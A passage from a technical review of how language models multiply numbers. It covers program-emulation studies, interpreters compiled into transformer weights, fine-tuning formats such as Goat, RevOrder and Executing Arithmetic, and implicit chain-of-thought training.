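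Loops were harder. The researchers nested up to nine loops and kept the results between −1,024 and 1,024 so that large numbers would not cause errors. For the better models, accuracy fell most sharply beyond two levels of nesting. Digit-by-digit multiplication needs two levels, one for each operand. GPT-4 did better than Llama 3 on the most deeply nested programs while writing less. In its records, it often guessed the result from the pattern of the code instead of working through the passes.

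Sorting programs gave a similar result. With lists of 40 numbers, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote much less than with shorter lists and often just gave the sorted list, usually correctly. La Malfa and colleagues call this a "lazy execution regime". Skipping the steps works because every correct sorting program gives the same output for a given list, but it can cause small errors, as when a list contained 58 four times and the model's sorted version contained it only three times.

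To test whether models were emulating programs or recognizing them, the researchers slightly changed five well-known programs. For example, they replaced a program for the Fibonacci numbers with one of about the same length for the Padovan numbers, a related sequence. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on the originals and much less accurate on the variants, although the variants took no more work to follow.

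One variant was meant to sort a list in descending order by replacing each pair of neighbours with their maximum and then their minimum. Neither GPT-3.5-Turbo nor GPT-4 got any instance of this variant right. The first replacement overwrites a number that the second still needs, so the pair 3, 5 becomes 5, 5 and the 3 disappears. The code therefore does not sort the list, and a model that assumes it does and returns a sorted list will be wrong.

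The faulty pseudocode of Tuncer and colleagues allows the same kind of test for multiplication. It gives 1,177 for 29 × 43, so a model that returns the correct product, 1,247, has not emulated the program.

La Malfa and colleagues also proposed Chain of Simulation, a prompt with instructions to simulate the program instruction by instruction, report the trace after each iteration, and then think step by step and give the output. It nearly always raised accuracy on the altered programs, but usually only slightly. On straight-line code, it helped GPT-4 but left Llama 3 unchanged or slightly worse. On nested loops, it helped Llama 3 a little but made GPT-4 worse, because GPT-4 had been doing well there by guessing from patterns. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help on straight-line code and hurt Llama 3 on longer programs, partly because the examples used up space the model needed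 for its trace.

*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by most of the same researchers, added tests of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In one test, only five lines of each program affected the answer. GPT-4o did well on short programs, but its accuracy dropped to zero as they grew towards 50 lines.

All of these models are now old. The LessWrong test is close to emulating straight-line code, and GPT-6 Astra's results in it suggest that we can infer little about the best models of late 2026 from the lengths at which GPT-4 and GPT-4o failed. The results don't show whether the newer models follow an unfamiliar program or recognise a familiar one.

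### Training a network to run programs

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network solely to execute programs. They designed a small language, MicroPy, that can express any computation but has no built-in arithmetic. Numbers are strings of bits, and a program that multiplies must compute the product using comparisons, conditions and updates.

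Each step of a run is either a lookup, such as finding the current value of a variable, or a simple replacement, such as choosing one branch of a condition. The network reads the program, the current values and the unfinished part of the calculation, and writes the next step. A rule called PENCIL then deletes intermediate work that is no longer needed and keeps its result. This keeps the input to each step within 4,096 tokens, however long the run becomes.

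The network was small, with 59.5 million weights. Xu and colleagues trained it on steps from randomly generated programs, most of which computed nothing meaningful, and limited each program's trace to 128 lines. They tested it on human-written programs, including one that multiplies binary numbers of 2 to 10 bits. The network got every token right in all nine multiplication runs. The longest run took 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training limit.

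These weights are learned, and the network determined every step itself, so this is evidence that training can produce an exact emulator over some range. However, the range is small, since a 10-bit number is at most 1,023. Nine perfect runs also put a lower bound of only about 72% on the success rate. The 24,379 lines in those runs are stronger evidence. If they count as independent trials, the error rate per line is below about 1 in 8,000. Even at that rate, a run of 7,552 lines would fail more often than not, so the true error rate is probably much lower, but this test cannot measure how much lower.

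Multiplying by emulating a general-purpose language also takes many steps. By the formula given earlier, Mohsenvand's Sketchpad multiplies two four-digit numbers in 48 steps. Xu and colleagues' network takes thousands, but it can also run other programs. It cannot hold a conversation. Xu and colleagues trained it only once, so it is unclear how much the result depends on that particular run.

### Computers built into the weights

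Other researchers calculate the weights directly instead of training them. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) calls this neural compilation. Software translates a program into a network's weights, as an ordinary compiler translates it into processor instructions. Early work aimed mainly to understand what transformers can compute. For example, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* describes a network with hand-set weights that runs a small set of machine instructions when its output is fed back as input.

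*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, March 2026) presents an interpreter that Tzamos and colleagues at Percepta built into a transformer's weights. The network runs a program by producing its execution trace token by token, with no outside interpreter. A long run would normally be slow, because attention compares each new position with every earlier one. The system avoids this by giving each attention head only two dimensions and placing memory addresses on a parabola, as *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) explains.

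A simple version of the idea gives address i the point (2i, −i²) and a request for address q the point (q, 1). Attention scores the match by multiplying the points coordinate by coordinate and adding the results:

2qi − i² = q² − (i − q)²

The score is highest when i = q, so the request matches the right address. Because all the points lie on a curve, a search can find the best match without checking each one, in time that grows only with the logarithm of the trace's length. This makes it possible to run millions of steps in seconds.

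Tzamos motivates the work by saying that even multiplying two numbers is nearly impossible for language models without tools. Mohsenvand's results show that this is no longer true of the best models. An interpreter inside the network is still interesting because its designers know what procedure the weights carry out, which nobody knows in comparable detail for a trained model.

Percepta's network is specialised for running programs. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, instead added circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to two ordinary language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Sah lengthened the list of numbers at each position and reserved the new entries for arithmetic, so the original entries could still handle language. He calculated the new weights from formulas, without training examples.

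These models rescale the whole list before each layer, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold from token to token, so a stored 7 might arrive as 0.7 or as 70. To correct for this, Sah's circuits store a known reference value beside the digit and compute the ratio of the two. The factor cancels out because it is the same for both.

On 1,200 problems that Sah describes as six-digit arithmetic, Granite made ten errors, scoring 99.17%, and Qwen scored 100%. With a more precise number format for the added circuits, both scored 100%. The format matters because a circuit should carry only when a total is large enough, and a rounding error of 0.5 can change whether it carries. Sah proves that with 32-bit numbers the error stays below 0.15 for values up to 81, the largest product of two digits. With the coarser 16-bit format, there is no such guarantee above 28. For comparison, adapters trained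 on 12,800 examples reached 42.2% on Granite and 61.7% on Qwen.

The multiplication problems were easier than "six-digit" suggests. Sah limits the degrees of the two operands to a total of 5. If the degree is the highest power of ten in a number, the operands can have at most seven digits between them, so the circuit could multiply a three-digit number by a four-digit one, but not two four-digit numbers. The scores also combine multiplication with addition and subtraction.

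Sah's circuits carry out three fixed operations and don't run programs. Other projects are developing general computers inside pretrained models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on Qwenputer, Divyansh Agrawal's project to compile a computer into a pretrained model's weights. In all these constructed systems, a correct product is evidence that the designer's procedure works, not that a language model has learned to multiply.

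### How emulation fails

Errors in an emulated program can come from the arithmetic or from the bookkeeping around it. In the loop for 29 × 43, some typical mistakes would have these effects:

| Mistake | Final total |
|---|---|
| The model skips the second pass | 87 |
| It forgets to update `shift`, so the second row keeps the factor 1 | 203 |
| It uses the old value 0 for `total` in the second pass | 1,160 |
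| It calculates 29 × 4 as 106 | 1,147 |

A user would notice the first two with such small numbers, but bookkeeping errors are harder to spot when the operands are longer. If a model leaves out the first row when multiplying two 20-digit numbers, only about the last 21 of some 40 digits are likely to change, and the answer still looks reasonable.

La Malfa and colleagues found most of these mistakes in GPT-4o's replies. The model skipped updates, used old values after a program had reset a variable to zero, and made errors with minus signs and repeated doubling. It also often stopped partway through the trace and gave an answer anyway.

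When a model uses a value that is too old or too recent, the error can be hard to spot because the value does occur in the program. In an example from La Malfa and colleagues' 2024 paper, a program copies the variable a3 into a4 when a3 is 20. GPT-4 correctly noted that this was the last change to a4, but it kept updating a3 and gave a4 the later value of a3, 22.

In another example, a model that had to follow five short loops, each repeated ten times, described what each loop does and gave the end value without writing out the ten passes. For a variable that starts at 1, it described ten multiplications by −2 and gave the result as −1,024. The paper presents this reply as a correct simulation, but multiplying 1 by −2 ten times gives 1,024, because the ten sign changes cancel out.

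Sometimes the final answer doesn't follow from the trace, as in the restoration errors that Dziri and colleagues found in written multiplication. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad stores intermediate results but doesn't check the step from one to the next.

An interpreter can make that check by running each line, but it could also run the whole program without the model.

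### When emulation is worth using

For multiplication, emulation makes little sense when an interpreter is available. Without one, the model has to do the arithmetic itself, but a program is still not an obvious format, because ordinary written multiplication needs less text and has fewer variables to update. The closest comparison is Li and colleagues' multi-step arithmetic task, where text-davinci-003 did much better with a chain of thought than by emulating code. A developer who wants to try emulation should use a program whose lines each do one small calculation, and compare it with ordinary written steps on the same model and problems.

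Emulation is more useful when part of a program has no exact definition. To total an invoice from a customer's email, a model may have to decide which items the customer ordered. Chain of Code lets the model make that decision inside a program and runs the multiplication in Python.

Emulation can also test whether a model follows instructions exactly. The test should use programs altered so that their output differs from the familiar answer, and should score the trace as well as the final value. A model that passes on the standard multiplication loop but returns 1,247 for the faulty version has recognised the task without running the code.

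## Fine-tuning a model to write out the steps

When no interpreter is available, developers can train a model on worked examples so that it writes out the steps of a multiplication. The examples are easy to generate, but choosing a layout for them is harder. A model produces one token at a time and can't change what it has written, so a layout that suits a person working on paper may not suit a model.

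### One token per digit

*Goat* (Liu and Low, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about a million synthetic arithmetic problems. LLaMA gives every digit its own token. GPT-4's tokenizer keeps 748 as one token but splits 7481 into 748 and 1, and 74815 into 748 and 15, so the token that contains a given digit depends on the length of the number.

Liu and Low credit most of Goat's success to LLaMA's consistent splitting of numbers into single digits. They fine-tuned Bloom, OPT, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, which group digits irregularly, on the same data, and all five struggled even with addition. These models also differ from LLaMA in their original training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. Testing ChatGLM, which also splits numbers into digits, would have been a useful check, but Liu and Low left it for later work.

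If a model's tokens can hold several digits, a developer can put a separator between digits so that each one gets its own token. Lai, Xu and colleagues did this in *Executing Arithmetic* (2024) with Llama 3.1, which otherwise groups digits in threes.

Giving each digit its own token is not enough by itself. Dziri and colleagues trained a GPT2-XL from scratch with one token per digit, and it still failed when it had to give the product without writing out the steps.

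### The order of the digits

We normally write a number with its leading digit first, before the carries that digit may depend on. If the model writes the units digit first, each digit depends only on digits and carries it has already worked out.

*RevOrder* (Shen, Shen and Zhu, 2024) measures the difference by counting sequential intermediate digits, which are the digits that a model needs for its next output digit but has not written down. The count for a whole calculation is the highest value it reaches at any point. In 123 + 179 = 302, the leading 3 depends on the carries from the units and the tens, so the count is 2. For longer sums, it can grow in proportion to the number of digits. If the model writes the answer in reverse, as 203, it never needs more than the last carry, so the count stays at 1 for sums of any length.

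Shen and colleagues put the count at no more than 6n² + n for a product of two n-digit numbers written in one go. The limit is 26 for 29 × 43 and 2,420 for two 20-digit numbers.

The measure was tested on sums of two 15-digit numbers, using several models with the same training data and settings. Accuracy fell as the longest run of consecutive carries grew. Larger models handled longer runs, but the benefit of extra size shrank as the runs lengthened. The measure excludes copying, counting and single-digit products, so it describes the layout rather than what a particular network stores.

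Reversal isn't the only solution. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, used GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right and corrects earlier digits when a carry arrives. For multiplication, it uses the same column sums as ordinary column multiplication but starts with the largest place:

| Column | Column sum | Running answer |
|---|---|---|
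| Hundreds | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 9 × 4 = 42 | 80 + 42 = 122 |
| Units | 9 × 3 = 27 | 1,220 + 27 = 1,247 |

At each step, the model puts the last digit of the column sum at the end of the running answer and adds the rest to the digit before it. The model never has to predict a carry, but a late carry can change several digits it has already written. If the running answer is 199 and the next column sum is 12, the new answer is 2,002, and all three existing digits change. With reversed digits, a digit never changes once the model has written it.

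### How much to do in one step

Liu and Low chose their steps by experiment. They called a task learnable if fine-tuning soon taught the model to answer it directly with high accuracy. Copying, splitting a number into place values, adding two long numbers and multiplying a long number by a single digit all passed. Multiplying two multi-digit numbers did not, so they broke it into tasks that did:

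```
397 × 4429
= 4429 × (300 + 90 + 7)
= 4429 × 300 + 4429 × 90 + 4429 × 7
= 1328700 + 398610 + 31003
= 1727310 + 31003
= 1758313
```

The model splits the smaller number, which keeps the list of products short. It writes all the products on one line, then adds the first two numbers on each later line and copies the rest. The running example becomes 43 × (20 + 9) = 860 + 387 = 1,247.

To find out which lines mattered, Liu and Low removed them one at a time and retrained the model on four-digit products. Without any intermediate steps, accuracy stayed at zero. Removing the running subtotals hurt accuracy the most, while the model did almost as well without the split or the expansion. For two-digit products, the model needed nearly ten passes through every possible problem to reach about 90% accuracy when trained on direct answers, but only one pass when trained with the steps.

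Some small models still make mistakes when adding the rows, as Qwen3-8B did in the earlier example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model wrote the same two rows and added them correctly.

Shen and colleagues kept the split into place values but wrote every intermediate result in reverse. In their example, the model first expands 12 × 4567 to 12 × 4000 + 12 × 500 + 12 × 60 + 12 × 7.

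| Step | What the model writes, units first | Ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 00084, 0006, 027, 48 | 48,000, 6,000, 720, 84 |
| Add in pairs | 00045, 408 | 54,000, 804 |
| Add again | 40845 | 54,804 |

A marker before each reversed number shows which way to read it. Turning 40845 into 54804 at the end needs no arithmetic, so ordinary software can do it. In this format, the partial products of 29 × 43 are 0611 (1,160) and 78 (87), and their sum is 7421 (1,247).

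Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, used much larger steps. Their model, MathGLM, splits a long expression into separate operations, such as 6 × 5 × 4 = 30 × 4 = 120. But it writes the product of two numbers in a single step, as in 1234 × 7809 = 9636306, however many digits they have. Shen and colleagues describe MathGLM as breaking multiplication into basic operations, but its published examples don't break down the product of two numbers.

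### What each step repeats

Written steps have to repeat some values so that the model can find them, but each repetition uses tokens and gives the model another chance to miscopy. Goat does one addition per line and copies the remaining numbers onto the next. With 20 products, its lines contain 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 1 number, for a total of 210. Adding the products in pairs, as RevOrder does, requires writing only 41 numbers.

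Shen and colleagues also removed lines that only restate earlier ones. They kept any digit the model needs for a later token, so that the number of sequential intermediate digits would not rise.

Lai and colleagues repeat much more. Each of their steps contains both operands, the carry and all of the output so far. This lets the model work from the current step alone, so its input grows with the length of the operands but not with the number of steps already taken.

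### The mix of operand lengths

Liu and Low drew numbers for the training data so that each order of magnitude was equally likely. If numbers are instead drawn uniformly from everything up to 16 digits, 90% have exactly 16 digits and about one in ten million have nine or fewer, so the training data would contain very few short numbers.

Covering every pair of operand lengths equally can still leave too few examples with short numbers. For addition, Lai and colleagues generated 20 random problems for each pair of lengths, going beyond 100 digits. With lengths from 1 to 100, only 81 of the 10,000 pairs have both operands under ten digits. The model did worse on short numbers than on long ones until they added more short examples.

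Random operands also rarely contain repeated digits, such as a run of nines or 456456, so a test that uses them would seldom reveal errors on these patterns. Lai and colleagues' model made such errors, writing one repetition too many or too few.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

These are the percentages of products that each model got exactly right. GPT-4's results are from May 2023, with direct answers.

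| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 6 × 6 | 8 × 4 | 16 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.5 |
| MathGLM, 2 billion weights | 98.3 | 94.9 | 89.9 | – | – | – |
| Goat, 7 billion weights | 97.8 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 88.1 | 99.7 |
| RevOrder, 1.1 billion weights | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The GPT-4 results in the table depend on the prompt, since Dziri and colleagues measured 59% accuracy for three-digit products. Liu and Low also asked GPT-4 to work step by step, but this barely helped. The model misaligned digits, miscopied numbers and made mistakes when multiplying by a single digit. It was more accurate when they showed it three examples of their decomposition.

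RevOrder made no errors on 1,000 problems of each size, which puts its error rate for each size below about 0.3%. The comparison with Goat doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reversing the digits, because the two models also differ in base model, training data and the way they add the products.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on school word problems with the digits of the results reversed, and the accuracy of the multiplications in its solutions rose from 95.8% to 98.8%. They did not split multi-digit products in this data, and one of the remaining errors was 24 × 125, which the model gave as 3,200 instead of 3,000.

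### MathGLM and Marcus's objection

Yang and colleagues built MathGLM to challenge the assumption that language models need a calculator. They trained it from scratch on 50 million arithmetic expressions with numbers of up to five digits, using one token per digit. They report "almost 100% accuracy" on multi-digit arithmetic in their abstract, but their results for multiplication were lower. The largest version got 89.9% of five-digit products right. In a separate test, it got 84 of 100 whole-number products and 33 of 100 decimal products right.

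Writing out the steps did help with long expressions. On a test set that mixed operations, the largest version scored 93.03% with steps and 40.76% without them. This is evidence that separating the operations helps, but the steps still didn't show the working within each multiplication.

Yang and colleagues then added 50,000 examples with numbers of 5 to 12 digits and trained the model further. On mixed expressions, its accuracy fell from 85% with five-digit numbers to 41% with twelve-digit numbers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Math is hard*, argued from these figures that the model had not learned multiplication. A calculator scores 100% at every length because it runs an algorithm. A steady decline, in his view, means the model generalises by similarity to its training examples. He concluded that language models on their own "remain stuck", though a hybrid system might work.

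The figures that Marcus read as multiplication scores cover expressions that mix several operations. MathGLM's scores on multiplication alone also decline, from 99.9% at two digits to 89.9% at five. The decline doesn't prove his point, because someone who knows the method but makes occasional slips would also get fewer products right as the numbers get longer.

The rate of decline is better evidence. If a product of two n-digit numbers takes 2n² steps, MathGLM's scores imply one error in about 8,000 steps at two digits, 1,050 at three, 610 at four and 470 at five. A solver that slipped at a fixed rate would not make more errors per step as the numbers grew. So the figures support Marcus's view of MathGLM, or at least of its direct answers. They are much weaker evidence about models that write out the steps of each product.

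His broader conclusion has not held up. RevOrder's accuracy did not decline at any length tested, and four general-purpose models in Mohsenvand's 2026 comparison got every product right up to 20 digits without tools. Marcus's test is still a good way to check whether a model has learned the general procedure, since accuracy should then stay level as the operands grow, including beyond the lengths in training.

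### "Executing Arithmetic": a model that runs a state machine

Lai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. Each step has two parts. The state records where the calculation stands, and the command lists what to do next. From the current state s_i and command c_i, the model writes the next pair:

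(s_(i+1), c_(i+1)) = f(s_i, c_i)

For addition, the state contains the two operands with their digits reversed, a pointer to the current digit of each, the carry, the output so far and a label for the stage of the calculation. Their example is 45 + 67:

| State | Command |
|---|---|
| Operands 5, 4 and 7, 6; nothing else filled in | Set the carry to 0 and start |
| At digits 5 and 7, carry 0 | Set the carry to 1, write 2, move both pointers |
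| At digits 4 and 6, carry 1, output 2 | Set the carry to 1, write 1, move both pointers |
| No digits left, carry 1, output 2, 1 | Write 1 and halt |
| Output 2, 1, 1 | None |

The model does the arithmetic when it writes a command. In the second row, it has to compute 5 + 7 = 12 to get the carry and digit to record. It then executes the command by writing the next state.

An aligner translates between this format and ordinary notation. It turns "45+67=" into the first row of the table and the last row into 112. An executor performs the steps in between. Both are adapters on the same base model, and each operation has its own pair. The runtime feeds each output back to the model as the next input.

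Some executors do no arithmetic of their own. Their commands call another operator, and the runtime then switches to that operator's adapter. When the called operator halts, its final state goes back to the caller, which continues from there. Multiplication works this way, using addition and a "less than" comparison. The published trace of 89 × 2 starts with a count and a total of zero:

| Call | Result | Count | Total |
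|---|---|---|---|
| Is 0 less than 2? | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 + 89 | 89 | 0 | 89 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 89 |
| Is 1 less than 2? | Yes | 1 | 89 |
| 89 + 89 | 178 | 1 | 178 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 178 |
| Is 2 less than 2? | No | 2 | 178 |

The method is therefore repeated addition with a counter. Multiplying by b takes b passes of three calls each, plus a final comparison, for a total of 3b + 1 calls, or 7 for 89 × 2 and 130 for 29 × 43. Each call takes several model outputs, so 29 × 43 takes more than 400 outputs. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, which multiplies digit by digit, takes 16 steps for the same problem.

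The number of calls grows with the value of the multiplier, so each extra digit makes it about ten times higher. One of Lai and colleagues' examples for the aligner is 652,202,674 × 9,560,505, which would take nearly 29 million calls. A 20-digit multiplier would take at least 3 × 10^19 calls.

The instructions in the multiplication training data describe a slightly different loop, which starts with a count of 1 and a total equal to the first operand. This loop saves one pass but returns the first operand instead of 0 when the multiplier is 0.

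Lai and colleagues tested multiplication only with multipliers from 1 to 15 and a first operand of 1 to 10 digits. Their tests of addition went much further:

| Task | Executing Arithmetic | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 5 digits | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Addition, 10 digits | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| Addition, 50 digits | 99.9% | 65.0% |
| Addition, 100 digits | 98.6% | 43.0% |
| Multiplication, multiplier 1–15 | 99.3% | 97.7% |

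The same base model, fine-tuned to give products directly, got 61.8% of the multiplications right. The abstract's claim about operands of up to 100 digits applies to addition, subtraction and comparison, but the paper has no such result for multiplication.

In 100-digit addition, the executor completed 99.6% of calculations correctly. The aligner was correct on 99.6% of conversions into the machine's format and 99.4% of conversions back, so reversing and copying digits caused more errors than adding them.

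The multiplication executor was right 99.5% of the time, with an average of 25 calls per problem. If errors are independent and equally likely in every call, a multiplier of 1,000 would reduce its success rate to about 55%, and one of 50,000 to nearly zero. The framework could instead replace this loop with an executor that shifts the first operand one place for each digit of the multiplier, which would need at most nine additions per digit, or 180 for a 20-digit multiplier.

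### Two training studies from 2026

Ben Slama and Armetta used even smaller steps in their experiment, described earlier, on multiplying a long number by a single digit. They first trained the model on 1,100 examples covering every single-digit product and every addition of a carry, which they deliberately let it memorise. They then trained it on 5,000 examples of extracting a digit from a number, followed by 5,000 of attaching digits to the left of a number. Finally, they trained it on 1,800 complete multiplications and tested it on another 200.

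In one example, the model multiplies 5,847 by 2. It starts with a carry of 0 and doubles the rightmost digit, 7, to get 14, so it writes 4 and carries 1. It then doubles the next digit, 4, and adds the carry to get 9. It continues through the remaining digits and puts the final carry in front, which gives 11,694.

The final accuracy of 42.1% was measured on only 200 test problems, so it is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The model also tended to stop before finishing, so the researchers used software to prompt it to continue, up to ten times. They describe this prompting as part of the method, so it may account for some of the improvement over the model that skipped the subtasks.

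The training examples may also have conflicted in how they number digits. In the published extraction example, the third digit of 393721 is 3, counting from the left. In the multiplication example, digit 1 of 5847 is 7, counting from the right. If the full data sets follow these examples, the model learned to count digits from the left and then had to count them from the right.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir trained a network of 86 million weights from scratch on the GASING method. They divided their 90,000 examples equally among addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using numbers of up to three digits. The questions and the working were in Indonesian, with numbers written sometimes as digits and sometimes as words. The 22,500 multiplication examples covered about 4.5% of all possible pairs of numbers that size, counting a × b and b × a as one.

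The network got over 80% of 10,000 new problems right across the four operations. It learned addition and subtraction first and multiplication later. It beat some of the larger general-purpose models the researchers compared it with. They didn't compare it with the same network trained on reversed digits, so the result doesn't show which digit order is better.

To study how the network learned, they also blocked its attention to an earlier part of the working while it was writing a step. Blocking a part that the step needed did more damage than blocking an unrelated part, even when the network still got most answers wrong. It had learned which values to combine before it could combine them correctly, and most of its early mistakes were in small calculations. Its accuracy then rose from under 10% to about 60% as those mistakes became rarer. Ben Slama and Armetta's model had the opposite problem,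 in that it could do the small calculations but couldn't reliably put them together.

### Numbers longer than those in training

None of these six studies tested length generalisation for multiplication.

| System | Multiplication in training | Longest products tested |
|---|---|---|
| Goat | Products of up to 12 digits | 6 × 6, 8 × 4 and 16 × 1 digits |
| RevOrder | Up to 8 × 8 and 16 × 1 digits | 6 × 6, 8 × 4 and 16 × 1 digits |
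| MathGLM | Up to 5 digits, then up to 12 in a small extra set | 5 × 5 digits |
| Executing Arithmetic | Includes multipliers above 15 | 10 digits × 15 |
| Ben Slama and Armetta | 4–6 digits × 1 digit | 6 × 1 digits |
| Lumbantobing and Situngkir | Up to 3 × 3 digits | 3 × 3 digits |

The 12-digit limit probably didn't apply to multiplying by a single digit, because Liu and Low's examples of that task include a 15-digit number. So Goat's 16 × 1 test is probably not an exception, even though its products have more than 12 digits.

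Liu and Low did test addition with longer numbers than the model was trained on. Training covered sums of up to 16 digits, and accuracy fell gradually from 17 digits onwards. The closest test for multiplication is Dziri and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3, in which the model failed on larger problems even though it wrote out its steps.

The format of the steps affects how much a model has to generalise. In Goat and RevOrder, multiplying a long number by one digit is a single step, so longer operands make that step longer. In Executing Arithmetic, each step of an addition handles one pair of digits, but the model also has to copy the whole state correctly, and the state grows with the operands. If each step instead uses only a few digits and a carry, a longer multiplication needs more steps but no new kinds of step, and a tester can check every possible input to a step.

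## Training a model to multiply without written steps

A model that writes out the steps of a multiplication is slower than one that gives the product directly, because it has to produce all of the working before the first digit of the answer. However, a model trained only on questions and answers often gets the middle digits wrong. Researchers have found several ways around this problem and have examined the internals of some of the networks that succeeded.

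### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Yuntian Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced implicit chain of thought, in which a model is trained with written steps but answers without writing them. This version needed a teacher network that wrote out the steps, an emulator that learned to predict the teacher's internal states, and a student that used those states to answer.

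Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, describe a simpler method that needs only one network. They first train it to write the steps and the answer. As training continues, they delete the earliest steps from the examples, a few tokens at a time, until only the operands and the product remain.

Bai and colleagues used the same method with this format, here for 8331 × 5015:

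```
1338*5105||55614+013380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614%%####56997714
```

Every number has its units digit first, and the symbols `||`, `%%` and `####` only separate the parts.

| Text | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `1338*5105` | 8331 × 5015 |
| `55614` | 8331 × 5 = 41,655 |
| `013380` | 8331 × 10 = 83,310 |
| `(569421)` | running sum: 124,965 |
| `0000000` | 8331 × 0 = 0, for the hundreds |
| `(5694210)` | running sum: still 124,965 |
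| `00055614` | 8331 × 5,000 = 41,655,000 |
| `56997714` | the product: 41,779,965 |

The example printed in their paper is missing one digit in the first row and one in the last. The missing digits follow from the arithmetic, and a line for 3719 × 3349 in the original code repository, *implicit chain of thought*, confirms the length of both rows.

The working in this example is 46 tokens long. Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data), always from the left:

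| Tokens removed | Working that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | `55614+013380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614` |
| 8 | `3380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614` |
| 16 | `421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614` |
| 24 | `0000(5694210)+00055614` |
| 32 | `4210)+00055614` |
| 40 | `055614` |
| 46 | none |

After the first removal, the network has to produce the running sum 124,965 without having written 41,655. It therefore has to compute the missing row internally. If x is the question, z_1 to z_m are the step tokens, y is the answer and s is the number of tokens removed so far, training minimises

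−log P(y, z_(s+1), …, z_m | x)

This is the ordinary next-token objective, applied to a text that keeps getting shorter.

Each removal changes the task, so the network's error suddenly rises. Yuntian Deng and colleagues used two measures to keep training stable. They reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, after each removal. About 2% of the time, they also removed at least one more token than planned, which gave the network some practice at the next stage. In a test on seven-digit numbers, accuracy collapsed and never fully recovered when they left out either measure or removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight.

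Removing steps from the right also worked much worse. The researchers suspect that the network can spread the early steps over the whole question but has only a few positions just before the answer for the late ones. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports the same disadvantage on a simpler task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, and finds that more attention heads make success more likely. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a variant that replaces the removed steps with padding tokens.

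Yuntian Deng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. For each problem size, they trained the model on 808,000 examples and tested it on 1,000.

| Digits | Step tokens | Trained on answers only | Writes the steps | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 74 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 × 7 | 148 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
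| 9 × 9 | 246 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The earlier teacher-based method reached 97% accuracy with four-digit operands but only 10% with five-digit ones. With nine-digit operands, the model that wrote no steps answered about 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them. With 11-digit operands, the model could no longer omit every step, but a version that wrote some of them got over 70% of answers right and was four times as fast as writing every step.

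The method is less dependable than the table suggests. One of two training runs on nine-digit operands failed, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. Training also takes longer as the operands grow, because there are more tokens of working to remove. Removing 246 tokens at eight per epoch takes 31 epochs. The paper says that the working grows exponentially with the number of digits, but its token counts grow roughly with the square of that number.

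### Which digits the network learns

Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest case in which ordinary training fails and implicit chain of thought works, so that they could compare in detail the networks each method produced. They settled on multiplying two four-digit numbers with a two-layer network that has four attention heads per layer. They trained both networks from scratch on the same 80,800 problems, about one in a thousand of all pairs of four-digit numbers.

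| Training | Network | Exact-match accuracy | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps gradually removed | 2 layers, 4 heads | 100% | 100% |
| Answers only | 2 layers, 4 heads | about 1% | about 81% |
| Answers only | 12 layers, 8 heads | about 1% | about 80% |

The test set had 1,000 problems, so the perfect score implies an error rate below about 0.3% for four-digit operands. The model trained on answers alone stopped improving after 13 epochs, and its result was the same after 60. At 81% digit accuracy, an eight-digit answer has about 1.5 wrong digits on average.

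The network trained only on answers made its errors in the middle digits. It learned the units and tens digits first, then the leading digit and eventually the hundreds digit, but it never fully learned the other four. In 41,779,965, for example, it would have learned the 4 at the front and the 965 at the end, but not all of the 1779 in between. Its digit accuracy was higher than the 55% expected from guessing those four digits, so it did learn something about them.

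The middle digits still produced a training signal, but their error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a state in which small changes to the weights no longer reduce the error even though much better weights exist. The 12-layer network stopped improving in the same way.

Other networks also learn the ends of the product first. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained to multiply a 40- or 50-digit number by a single digit learn the product's digits from both ends at once.

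### How the successful network multiplies

Bai and colleagues tested which operand digits each network used by replacing one operand digit at random and measuring how much the network's scores for each answer digit changed. In the network trained with implicit chain of thought, each operand digit affected the answer digit in its own place and those to its left, as it should. In the network trained only on answers, the lower operand digits did not properly affect the middle answer digits.

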